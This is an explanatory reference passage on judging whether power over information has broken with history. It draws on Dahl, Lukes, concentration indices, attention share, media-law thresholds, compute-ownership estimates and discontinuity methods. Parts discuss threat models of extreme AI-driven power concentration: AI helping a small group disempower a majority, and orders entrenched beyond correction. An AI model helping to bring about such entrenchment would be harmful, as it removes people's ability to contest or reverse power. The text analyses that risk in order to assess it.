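# How to judge whether concentrated power over information has broken with history

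## Stating what is being judged and by which criteria

Power over information is the ability to decide what other people can learn, say or store, or to know things about them that they cannot learn about you. Churches, royal censors, newspaper owners, telegraph companies and broadcasters have all held some of it. In the 2020s a handful of technology firms and a few states came to control much of the computing capacity, the data and the channels through which people get information. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether this breaks with history or continues a familiar pattern, and part of that disagreement cannot be settled until someone specifies what would count as a break.

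The ability takes four forms. A censor withholds information when he cuts the report of a mining accident from the morning paper, and families in the next valley never hear of it. The owner of a search engine selects information, because ten thousand pages may answer a question and the ranking determines which ten people read. A state broadcaster spreads information by sending the same bulletin to every home at seven o'clock. A telephone company observes its callers through records of who called whom and for how long, while the callers know nothing comparable about the company. These activities need not be sinister, since librarians and encyclopedia editors also select information.

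### Power over decisions, agendas and wants

The sociologist Max Weber gave the definition of power from which most later ones descend. For Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, power is the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The political scientist Robert Dahl made the idea into something one could in principle calculate. A has power over B, wrote Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. The amount of power, M, is then a difference between two probabilities:

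M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w)

Here w is an act by A and x is a response by B. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, M is zero, and polite requests give the professor no power over Jones's reading.

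Dahl's formula applies to information unchanged. Let w be a search firm's decision to move favourable coverage of a candidate to the top of its results, and x a voter's choice of that candidate. The firm's power in this matter is how much w changes the probability of x. If voters choose as they would have anyway, that power is zero, however many searches the firm handles. Dahl also required that A's act come before B's response, which is easy to forget with media. A newspaper that agrees with its readers because it prints what they already think has no power over them.

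Dahl distinguished four aspects of power. The *base* is the stock of resources that A can draw on, which has no effect until A uses it. The *means* is what A does, such as threatening or promising. The *scope* is the set of responses A can affect, and the *amount* is M, the change in the probability of those responses. He doubted that anybody could combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probabilities into a single scale. For example, a professor can get ten students to attend a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. Dahl thought nobody could say which of them has more power without being prepared to treat the two relations as comparable. The same problem applies to any single figure for power over information, and it is the main reason for using several criteria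 below instead of a score.

Two objections broadened this account of power. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, also political scientists, complained that students of power looked only at who won open disputes and missed the disputes that never open. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, first published in 1974, explains their notion of a *nondecision*, which is a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. A demand may therefore be suppressed before anyone voices it. This is agenda control, and Lukes (2012) counts censorship among its instruments. The censor in the mining accident example uses it to prevent an argument with the families about safety.

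Lukes then added that A can also exercise power over B by shaping what B wants. He lists the control of information and the mass media among the ordinary ways of doing so. This third kind of power is hard to demonstrate, because an observer who sees people accept an arrangement without complaint cannot easily tell whether somebody shaped their wants. Lukes acknowledges the difficulty and reports rival explanations of the same silence. James Scott, who studied slavery and serfdom, held that subordinates mostly feign consent and voice their dissent out of the masters' hearing. Jon Elster described people who limit their desires to what seems feasible. An observer cannot tell from silence alone which account is right, so a claim that the owner of a news feed has shaped its users' preferences needs some comparison with similar people whom the feed did not reach.

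Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that these additions change the concept very little. In his view, Dahl's abstract definition already covered agenda control and the shaping of wants, and the quarrel was really about how to detect power in a given town. He also repeats the sociologist Marion Levy's warning that whatever one builds into a definition becomes true by definition. Lukes had at first made harm to B's interests part of what power means, but he conceded in 2005 that this was a mistake, since teachers and parents have power that may benefit students and children. Following Levy's advice, this report uses "power" to mean the capacity that Weber and Dahl described, whether its holder uses it on decisions, agendas or wants. Whether anyone is harmed by it is a separate question that requires evidence.

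Observing fits this definition less neatly than withholding, selecting and spreading do. A telephone company that only keeps records has not yet changed what anybody does; in Dahl's terms, it has built up a base. But people who know they are being watched can change their conduct without any further act by the watcher. Lukes recalls Michel Foucault's use of the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates stay in order because they believe they are always watched. If people stop saying things because a record might exist, M is already above zero.

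### Compute, data and distribution

Concentration is the extent to which a few holders control a means that many others need. Three such means matter for information today. *Compute* is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. *Data* covers the text, images and records from which models learn, and also the records that show what particular people do. *Distribution* is the set of channels through which information reaches people: newspapers and broadcasts, search engines, feeds, chatbots. (Dahl would call all three bases, and keep "means" for the acts that exploit them. Outside his scheme the everyday sense of "means" is more convenient.)

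Both firms and states can hold each of these. A firm holds compute by owning data centres. A state can buy its own, or use export controls to decide who else may have the chips. States have also controlled distribution before. Reddy, in *AI-driven concentration of power*, treats Britain's submarine telegraph cables as a close historical analogue, because they landed preferentially on British territory and so put Britain at the centre of the world's information.

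The three means need not concentrate together. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures concentration in recorded ties between companies with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of all holders, and finds compute and hardware about twice as concentrated as data. A high share also does not amount to power by itself. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power, since a firm may have won its customers by being efficient. According to the same paper, a share becomes power through refusal, because the holder of an upstream means can deny it to rivals downstream. A firm with most of the world's chips but no ability to turn a customer away would have a large base and a small M.

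### Two frameworks without a baseline

Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs gave the most explicit definition of the danger that many writers fear in their mid-2026 post, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They define extreme concentration as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and in which the resulting order sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

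The definition has three requirements. First, AI must help the actor to *acquire* power. This can happen through better access to models, chips or data centres, or through another asset that makes the same AI more useful to one actor than to others, as a security service does for a repressive government. Second, the actor must use that power to *disempower* a majority politically, economically, by force or "epistemically" (by controlling what people know and believe). Censorship, disinformation and the algorithmic ordering of what people see are examples of the last. Third, the disempowerment must become *entrenched*. Stead and Hobbs list ways this might happen: leaders no longer need a coalition of generals and officials, the labour of workers and soldiers loses its value, a lead in capability helps the leader extend it, AI systems preserve fixed values after the people who set them have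 died, or societies can no longer do without the technology.

Because the definition requires all its conditions to hold together, it usefully excludes a chip maker with nine-tenths of its market that has disempowered nobody, and a dictatorship that owes nothing to AI. But Stead and Hobbs put no figure on "sufficient" power or "severe" disempowerment, or say how long an order must last before it counts as entrenched. Irreversibility is also hard to observe, because until somebody has tried to reverse an arrangement, people can only argue about what would happen. Stead and Hobbs repeatedly describe how things stood "historically", such as heads of state needing a ruling coalition, and they recommend historical case studies as one use of the framework. But they do not fix a *baseline*, meaning the past cases or trend against which to compare the present. Their definition also describes an end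 state, and power over information might break with its past long before anyone reached that state, or without anyone ever reaching it.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure power. It follows Dahl in treating power as a relation between pairs, and considers power in either direction between four groups: technology firms, government, academia and civil society. For each pair, the index would record A's bases and means of power over B, the scope of B's behaviour that A can affect, the *degree* (Dahl's "amount"), and what each side gives up when A influences B. If A is a social media company and B is one of its users, the bases are the company's data and money, the scope may include the user's political beliefs and emotions, and the degree is how much the company can change the chance of each response. Like Dahl, Kim and colleagues distrust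 a single total, and they would publish a profile for each actor alongside the figures for each pair.

The index has no values yet. Kim and colleagues supply the concept, which is the first of ten steps in the standard handbook for building such indicators. They propose to work out the rest by the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers anonymous questionnaires in rounds, seeing a summary after each, until the answers settle. Even a finished index would leave two gaps. First, "the technology sector" groups giants with start-ups, as the index's designers acknowledge, so power could pass from many firms to three without any movement between the groups. Second, the baseline would be in the 2020s, so the index could record a rise since then but could not show whether that rise is large compared with what the telegraph or radio brought about.

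Some writers claim a break with history without making such a comparison. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that the printing press, electricity and the internet mainly amplified the power of existing actors, whereas some AI systems now wield power in their own right. This claim of a difference in kind may be correct, but it depends on how they classify AI systems, and they do not test it against any past case in which people at the time might have said the same of the press.

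### Six criteria for a break

A *discontinuity*, or break, is a lasting change that takes one of two forms. A *break in degree* is a change in a measured quantity that is much larger than its past trend would predict. A *break in kind* is a change in what power depends on, that is, the conditions under which people hold, refuse or lose it, whether or not the measured shares change.

The six criteria in the table are this reference's own synthesis of Dahl's analysis of power, Stead and Hobbs's account of entrenchment, and the economics of concentration. The list does not appear in any of these sources.

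| Criterion | Observable sign | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Departure from past trend | A holder's share, or the quantity it controls, lies well outside what the earlier series predicts and stays there | The new values fit the old trend, or soon return to it |
| 2. A share above the historical peak | The largest holder has more of a means than any earlier holder had of a comparable one | Some earlier holder had as much or more, over a comparable population |
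| 3. Joint control of functions once held apart | One holder does what separate holders used to do, such as storing records, choosing sources and writing the answer | Separate holders still do these things, or earlier holders combined them too |
| 4. A measurable effect on beliefs or decisions | People exposed to the holder's choices believe or decide differently from similar people who were not | Sound comparisons find no difference, or none larger than older media produced |
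| 5. Less need for cooperators | The holder does with few people what once took many who could refuse | As many people as before can refuse, and their refusal hurts as much |
| 6. Resistance to the remedies that ended earlier concentrations | Old remedies fail when somebody tries them, or the conditions that made them work have gone | A remedy of a familiar kind cuts the holder's share or its freedom to act |

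Criteria 1 and 2 are similar but can give different results. If a firm's share of some channel jumps from 10 to 40 per cent in three years, where a monopolist two generations ago had 90, the jump may be far off trend but well below the historical peak. A share can also pass an old record simply by continuing a century-long trend. Judging departure from trend requires a series long enough to have a trend, and "Testing whether a change is a break or a trend" covers the tests. Comparing a share with the historical peak requires agreement on what to divide by. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems but also notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. A firm could hold most of the world's AI chips and still be small relative to world output.

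Joint control matters because separate control restrained each holder, though perhaps nobody designed it to. When one company delivers the mail, another prints the paper and a third keeps the bank records, someone deceived by one of them might find out through the others. Anyone who relies only on a single firm to keep their records, pick the sources and compose the reply loses that chance. But states have run the post, the telegraph and the broadcaster together, so anyone who calls joint control new has to say which functions no earlier holder combined.

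Criterion 4 moves from what holders have to what they can bring about. It is Dahl's M with a historical condition. A real effect on beliefs that is no bigger than a popular newspaper's is evidence of power but not of a break with history. A missing study leaves the criterion open, unlike a sound study that found no effect. Whether holders shape people's wants will often stay open in this way, for the reasons Lukes gave.

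The first four criteria can establish that somebody has more power over information than history would suggest, or that the power reaches into more functions and more minds. They cannot establish that the power depends on new conditions. A company with 95 per cent of a channel has an unusual amount of power, but it is an old kind of power if the company needs thousands of engineers to run the channel and a court can break it up. One condition on which power has depended is the work of cooperators, the officials, soldiers, employees and suppliers whom a ruler or owner needs and who can refuse. Lukes quotes Hannah Arendt's view that power belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group keeps together. If AI systems could do the group's work, a holder might keep the power after the group had gone, which would be a change in kind even if no market share had changed. 80,000 Hours illustrates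 the past need for people with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 at its peak. Whether that need is in fact falling is covered in "Checking whether those in control still depend on many people".

Criterion 6 concerns how power is lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Past means of correction have included court-ordered break-ups, rival technologies and changes of government. Showing that a remedy would be slow or expensive is not enough, because past remedies usually were too.

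The line between degree and kind may be artificial, because a large enough difference in degree may become a difference in kind. If so, the change must show in what the holder can do. At some size, it can ignore people it once had to persuade, or defy a court that once could have stopped it. Criteria 5 and 6 cover these signs. If neither appears, calling the difference one of kind only adds emphasis to the measured share.

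### Fixing the criteria before reading the evidence

The same data can support opposite conclusions. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, three measures rise between roughly December 2022 and June 2026: the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality; the share of the top tenth of companies; and the reciprocal of the HHI. The first two increases mean that activity became more unequal. The third means that it became less concentrated, because the reciprocal of the HHI is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index. Both readings are arithmetically sound, because the number of companies grew while the gap between the largest and the small ones widened. Someone who had not chosen a criterion in advance could report whichever result they preferred.

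The choice of quantity matters at least as much. The same study counts ties between companies, and for compute and hardware it finds concentration equivalent to about 18 equal companies. Stead and Hobbs cite a figure that puts over two-thirds of the world's AI compute under the control of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Even if those three held equal shares, the index would be at least 1,480 on its usual scale of 0 to 10,000, equivalent to at most seven equal holders. The two results don't contradict each other, because ties and computing capacity are different quantities. But a judge who chooses between them after seeing the results is in effect choosing the verdict.

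Baldwin recalls that critics of Dahl's study of New Haven, which found different people influential on different issues, accused its school of using concepts and methods that settled the conclusion in advance. Writing the criteria down first does not remove that danger, because a person can also choose criteria to reach a verdict. The right-hand column of the table guards against this. Some of the results in it are quite possible. 80,000 Hours, though alarmed, allows that the number of leading AI companies might grow quickly, or that laggards might catch up. The choice of past cases also has to come first, because almost any present-day holder of power over information will look unprecedented next to a free press with many owners, and hardly any will next to a wartime censor.

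## Choosing a measure of concentration

Two of the six criteria, departure from past trend and a share above the historical peak, require a number. Calculating it means deciding who counts as a holder, which things belong to the same market, how to combine the shares and what total to divide by. These decisions often change the result more than errors in the data do.

### Who counts as a holder, and in which market

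OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, so it hardly appears in a count of chip owners, though it may well have been the largest user at the end of 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. All five are American, so a count by the owner's home country treats the United States as a single holder with at least 71 per cent.

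These counts are all valid, but each measures power over a different act. A user decides what the chips compute now, an owner can decline to renew the lease, and a government can forbid the export of next year's chips. The right unit to count is whoever could perform the act in question. For news, that is usually the ultimate owner, who can give several outlets the same instruction. In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat (2019) therefore combine all outlets in which one company or person holds at least a quarter of the shares, so Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* count as one holder.

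Competition authorities usually define a market by asking which products customers would accept as substitutes. For media, this tends to produce one market for radio, another for newspapers and so on. Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, objects that such markets are too narrow, because a democracy needs informed citizens and it makes no difference whether they get their news on paper or on a screen. The markets are also too broad, because most of what radio and television carry is not news.

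The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Measured platform by platform, American media looked fragmented, with HHIs of 545 for radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers on figures that Prat cites. Yet a standard book on the same industry used market shares to argue that five companies dominated it. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission tried to combine the platforms in a single index. It gave broadcast television a weight of 33.8 per cent and newspapers 20.2 per cent, for example, but treated every outlet on a platform as equal, so a channel with hardly any viewers counted as much as the most popular one. An appeals court struck the index down for its "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies".

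### Combining the shares

The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest holders, often the top three, four or five. It works even when nobody has counted the small holders, but it hides how the leaders divide that share. The combined share of the top four is 100 per cent whether four firms have 25 per cent each or one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each.

The HHI distinguishes these cases by squaring each share before adding:

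HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ to sₙ are the percentage shares of all n holders. The index is 4 × 625 = 2,500 for the four equal firms and 4,900 + 300 = 5,200 for the lopsided market. Squaring makes small holders almost irrelevant, since a hundred firms with 0.1 per cent each add only one point in total. It also makes the effect of a merger easy to calculate, because the index rises by 2ab when holders with shares a and b combine. A merger of firms with 10 and 5 per cent therefore adds 100 points.

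The HHI describes a whole market, which is a drawback for anyone worried about a single holder. A market with one owner at 30 per cent and hundreds of tiny ones has an HHI of about 900, roughly the same as a market of eleven equal firms. Both measures also depend on getting the total right. If the total used is twice the true one, every share is half its true size and the HHI is a quarter of its true value.

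### Attention share

Prat starts from the individual voter instead of the platform. If a person gets news from n sources, each source has 1/n of that person's attention. A source's *attention share* is the average of this fraction over the whole population, and an owner's attention share is the sum of the shares of the sources it owns.

Attention shares can differ widely from ordinary market shares. Suppose there are ten people, and a company called Harwick owns one television channel, one newspaper and one website. One person watches only Harwick's channel, another reads only its newspaper, and a third uses only its website. The other seven each follow one channel, one newspaper and one website, all with different owners, and no two people share an outlet. Each medium then has eight outlets with one follower each, so Harwick has 12.5 per cent of each medium, and the HHI of each is 1,250.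 But three of the ten people get all their news from Harwick, so its attention share is 30 per cent, against 3.3 per cent for each of the other owners.

An HHI calculated from these attention shares would not be alarming either. It would be about 1,130, because 21 small owners hold the attention not held by the largest owner. In this example, only the largest owner's share shows anything unusual.

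Prat then asks how much an owner with attention share a could do to an election. Suppose that with unbiased news candidate B would get a fraction s of the votes. The owner now throws everything behind candidate A and, if voters are completely gullible, wins over a fraction a of the electorate. B keeps (1 − a)s. The strongest opponent whom A can still tie is the one for whom (1 − a)s = ½, and the lead that the owner has wiped out is 2s − 1. That lead is the power index, π:

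π = a / (1 − a)

For Harwick π is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, enough to turn a defeat by 71 to 29 into a tie. Like Dahl's M, the index measures how far one party's act changes what others do. But M is the actual change, while the index describes an extreme case in which everyone believes the biased reports, nobody switches to another source and the other outlets carry on as before. If only a fraction ν of voters is naive enough to believe the reports, Kennedy and Prat replace a with νa in the formula. With one naive voter in ten, Harwick's index falls to 0.03.

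Prat applied this formula to American surveys of news consumption and calculated that in 2012 News Corp, the owner of Fox News, could have closed a gap of 22 percentage points if all voters were naive. That is more than the margin in almost all US presidential elections. Comcast could have closed 15 points and Time Warner 12. The figures are higher still under the least favourable assumptions about how many news items voters take in. When Prat instead used estimates from studies of how Fox News and newspapers had actually affected votes, the effects were about a tenth as large, and News Corp had a 9 per cent probability of swinging a presidential election. The larger figures assume that voters believe everything they are told, so they are not findings about what News Corp did.

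Kennedy and Prat extended the method to 36 countries with an online survey of more than 72,000 people in early 2017. On average, a country's leading media organisation had an attention share of about 12 per cent, and the top five together had about a third. The BBC had 25 per cent in the United Kingdom, which gives it a power index of 0.34. In the United States, Facebook reached more respondents than News Corp (52 per cent against 46) but had a smaller attention share (6 per cent against 10), because people who got news from Facebook tended to use more sources. The HHI of attention shares ranged from 269 in Greece to 1,526 in Taiwan, with the United States at 317.

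These figures are less reliable than they look. The survey did not record how much time people spent on each source, so a website that somebody glances at once a week counts for as much as the bulletin they watch every evening. The results also depend heavily on the sample. When Kennedy and Prat applied the same formula to a face-to-face British survey from 2016, the BBC's power index was 0.65, which implies an attention share of 39 per cent instead of 25. They count news aggregators such as Google News as separate sources because whoever sets the algorithm can favour some stories. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that summarises newspapers would have its own attention share.

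The main obstacle to historical comparison is that calculating attention share requires data on individuals' use of all media. The American surveys that supply such data go back only to the 1990s, according to the World Economic Forum (2014), so nobody can calculate the attention share of William Randolph Hearst's newspapers in 1898. But an outlet's share of a population's attention cannot exceed the fraction of the population it reaches, so an old newspaper's reach is an upper limit on its attention share. Criterion 2 would be met if a present-day holder's attention share exceeded the reach of every earlier holder. Otherwise, the comparison would be inconclusive.

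### Thresholds in law

Legislators and competition authorities have turned some of these quantities into thresholds, which can serve as ready-made criteria for judging concentration. The figures here come from the texts as adopted. Governments sometimes revise them (the American threshold for a highly concentrated market was 2,500 until 2023), so anyone relying on one should check the text in force.

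Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 measures concentration by audience share. If one company's television channels average at least 30 per cent of the audience over a year, the treaty presumes that the company has dominant power over opinion, and regulators may not license further channels for it. The presumption can apply from 25 per cent if the company also dominates a related media market. The rule was designed for private broadcasters that accumulate national channels. A search engine that owns no channel has an audience share of zero however many people rely on it, and Harwick, with an eighth of television, would be well below both thresholds.

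The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 requires each EU country to assess media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence, but it sets no percentage threshold. The assessment must consider the likely effect on the formation of public opinion, the online environment, and the merging companies' other interests. Because the test applies only to mergers, it could cover Harwick if it bought another outlet but would not cover an owner who grew by attracting readers. *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes an attention-share review for media mergers, which would add a numerical measure to this kind of assessment.

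The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 uses size and reach instead of shares. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets thresholds for both. The company must have had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and must offer the same core service, such as a search engine or a social network, in at least three member countries. That service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The act is meant to cover platforms that businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach their customers. Because it counts users, regulators don't have to argue over how to define the market. But 45 million is only about a tenth of the EU's population, and the BBC reached 79 per cent of Kennedy and Prat's British respondents,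 so a gatekeeper's reach need not be unusual by the standards of older media.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged firm with over 30 per cent of the market. The guidelines are designed to catch mergers that would let firms raise prices or offer worse terms. When the index is calculated from shares of attention, no country in Kennedy and Prat's survey reaches 1,800, not even the United Kingdom with the BBC.

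All four thresholds mark what lawmakers or regulators consider too much concentration, and none refers to what was usual in the past. A holder who crosses one may therefore be a proper target for regulation without being historically unusual.

### Five AI developers in December 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and answering users. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those estimates, and the final column also assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide.

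| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Share of the five | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
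| Sum of squared shares | | | about 2,220 | about 325 |

If these five companies are the whole market, the HHI is about 2,220, well over the American threshold of 1,800. But with five holders, the index cannot fall below 2,000, its value when each has 20 per cent. Defining the market as five companies therefore guarantees a result above the threshold, however the chips are divided among them.

The alternative is to divide by all the AI chips in the world, but it is hard to find a total for the same date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some of those chips were not yet fully installed. If chips start running one quarter after sale, about 16 million were in use, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. Running chips are the better match because the developers' figures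 describe capacity in use. With a total of 16 million, the five developers hold a combined share of about 38 per cent and add about 325 points to the world index. These figures fall to 31 per cent and 208 points with a total of 20 million, and rise to 51 per cent and 578 points with 12 million.

An earlier total of "more than 15 million" would put the five's contribution at no more than 370. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* and dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The later estimate of 20 million supersedes this count of chips sold, which was probably lower because the Nvidia accounts behind it ran only to October 2025, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* indicates.

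The 325 points are only part of the HHI of the world's compute, because the users of the other 62 per cent add to it too. If none of them used more compute than OpenAI, they could add at most about 650 points, and the index would stay below 1,000. If they were many small users, it would hardly rise above 325.

Compared with this, the uncertainty about each developer matters little. If DeepMind used 2.549 million and the other four medians are right, the five-company index rises from 2,220 to about 2,450. The estimates do differ in quality, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converts this into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the first result. Anthropic's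 figure rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, its rival, estimated Anthropic's capacity. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch has to guess how the parent companies split their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing advertisements.

Which index to use depends on the question. Defining the market as a few developers is defensible if the question is how many companies compete to build the most capable models, though the market should then include any other serious contender. But the five-company figure is wrong as a measure of who controls the world's AI computing, because most of that computing happens outside those companies.

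### Nvidia's share of sales and of capacity

A similar confusion affects statements about Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2024 Nvidia had about 80 per cent of sales by value but only 61 per cent by computing capacity. Much of the difference comes from prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, roughly $27,700 per H100-equivalent in that quarter, and Google's at what Google pays its suppliers, roughly $11,500. Nvidia's share by value therefore partly reflects its profit margin.

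Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, about 65 per cent of the 20 million sold by all companies. The 80 per cent figure measures money in a single quarter rather than the total capacity sold to date, so it does not show that Nvidia controls four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Nvidia also does not control the chips it has delivered, because the buyer decides what runs on them. It can still choose who gets the next delivery, and its share of current sales by capacity is a better guide to that power than its share of the stock. Even then, a refusal hurts only a customer who cannot buy elsewhere.

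No measure of concentration, including share of attention, shows how many people would believe a slanted bulletin. On Kennedy and Prat's formula, the BBC's 25 per cent share of attention could give it any power from zero, if no viewer would believe such a bulletin, to 0.34, if all of them would. To move one percentage point of the vote, the BBC would need about 8 per cent of voters to be naive enough to believe it, and to move five points it would need 36 per cent.

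## Testing whether a change is a break or a trend

Historians have often meant different things when arguing over continuity. In his 1962 essay "On the Concept of Continuity in History", the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron distinguished several meanings, including a constant direction of change, a stable rate of change and a long chain of causes behind an event. One case can be continuous in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose a newspaper group's share of readers rises by one point a year for twenty years and then by five points a year. The share keeps rising, but at a different rate. If the group spent those twenty years buying the presses that later let it grow faster, the causes of its faster growth began long before the rate changed. Gerschenkron concluded that continuity is a tool historians make for questioning their material, not something already present in it.

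In criterion 1 (departure from past trend), continuity means a stable rate, while criteria 5 and 6 concern the conditions that power depends on.

### Strong and moderate claims of rupture

Many social theorists have seen ruptures where others see slow change. In *Discontinuism and Its Discontents*, Hewson (2019) describes what he calls strong discontinuism, which means holding most of six beliefs about some feature of the modern world: that it is recent, has shallow roots, appeared suddenly, came from a large transformation, belongs to an era sharply divided from the one before, and probably won't last. One of his examples is Karl Polanyi, who held that markets had mattered little until British legislation created market society in the nineteenth century, and that such a society would destroy itself. Hewson replies that markets mattered more in earlier centuries than Polanyi allowed, and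 that market society has proved durable.

Hewson defends a moderate version, which accepts that large changes happen but holds that they build on older foundations. He mainly objects that claims of rupture overlook these foundations. For example, the regions that had nations before modern times, such as Europe and East Asia, are largely the ones with strong nations today. An influential school dates nations from the late eighteenth century and regards them as products of industry, print or mass schooling, but if that fully explained nations, they should be about equally easy to build anywhere.

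The same objection applies to stories about AI that begin in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They will contain a break partly because they leave out the years in which the same companies acquired their data centres, users and cash. Still, moderate discontinuism is more useful as a reminder than as a test. It allows for old and new components and for slow and fast changes, so almost any history is compatible with it, and Hewson doesn't specify how large a change must be before it no longer counts as moderate.

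Strong discontinuists also tend to infer that an arrangement that arose suddenly may vanish suddenly. People who worry about AI and power, such as Stead and Hobbs, fear instead that a new arrangement may become permanent. How quickly power became concentrated supports neither conclusion, so resistance to remedies is a separate criterion.

### Converting a jump into years of past progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out a simple way to put a number on a departure from trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wanted to know how often technologies had leapt ahead of their past. Its researchers choose a quantity, such as the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and collect its historical values. For each new value, they estimate how fast the quantity had been growing, work out how many years of growth at that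 rate the new value represents, and subtract the years that actually passed:

D = (new value − last value) / (past growth per year) − (years since last value)

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the past rate, that increase of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the discontinuity D is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred years or more large. If a quantity stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected growth at once, D is zero.

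The result depends heavily on the estimate of past growth. If the quantity had been growing by only 0.2 units a year, the same jump to 800 would be a discontinuity of 995 years. A nearly flat past makes even a small rise look like a large discontinuity. The result also depends on the shape of the trend. If growth is exponential, the first term of the formula becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the two values, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growth of two units a year from 600 is a rate of a third of one per cent. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 takes about 86 years, so D falls from 95 to 81.

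AI Impacts' researchers use judgement to choose the shape and starting year of each trend, and lean towards exponential curves when in doubt. They do not score a value that has fewer than two earlier values, because there is no trend to compare it with. They call a discontinuity "robust" if they judge that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, applies the method to 38 trends. The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, but judged only 20 of them robust. Fourteen of the robust ones were also large, and these came from ten events. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the fourteen. Because the researchers had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. None of the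 case studies measures anyone's share of anything, so the figures are little help in estimating how often ownership, rather than technology, jumps.

Several of the cases concern information. AI Impacts counted the books Western Europe had produced in the previous hundred years, at intervals of 50 or 100 years from 600 to 1800. The series has five discontinuities of more than ten years, four of them over a hundred. Only the last two came after the invention of the printing press, so book production also appears to have jumped before printing, though the data are sparse. Printing had a clearer effect on the growth rate. Output had been doubling every 104 years, and shortly after the press arrived it began to double every 43. The price of books also fell steeply, but the earlier price trend is too unclear to show whether this was a substantial discontinuity.

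Whether the telegraph broke with trend depends on the quantity measured. The first transatlantic cable, in 1858, put the speed of a short message 2,085 years ahead of trend, and the second, in 1866, added another 1,335 years. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the capacity of telecommunications multiplied by the distance covered. Speed is the relevant quantity for judging whether a government could send orders across an ocean in time to matter, and capacity for judging how much traffic a network could carry. The 1858 cable failed within weeks, but the method still scores it above its successor because it evaluates one value at a time and, unlike criterion 1, doesn't consider whether the gain lasted.

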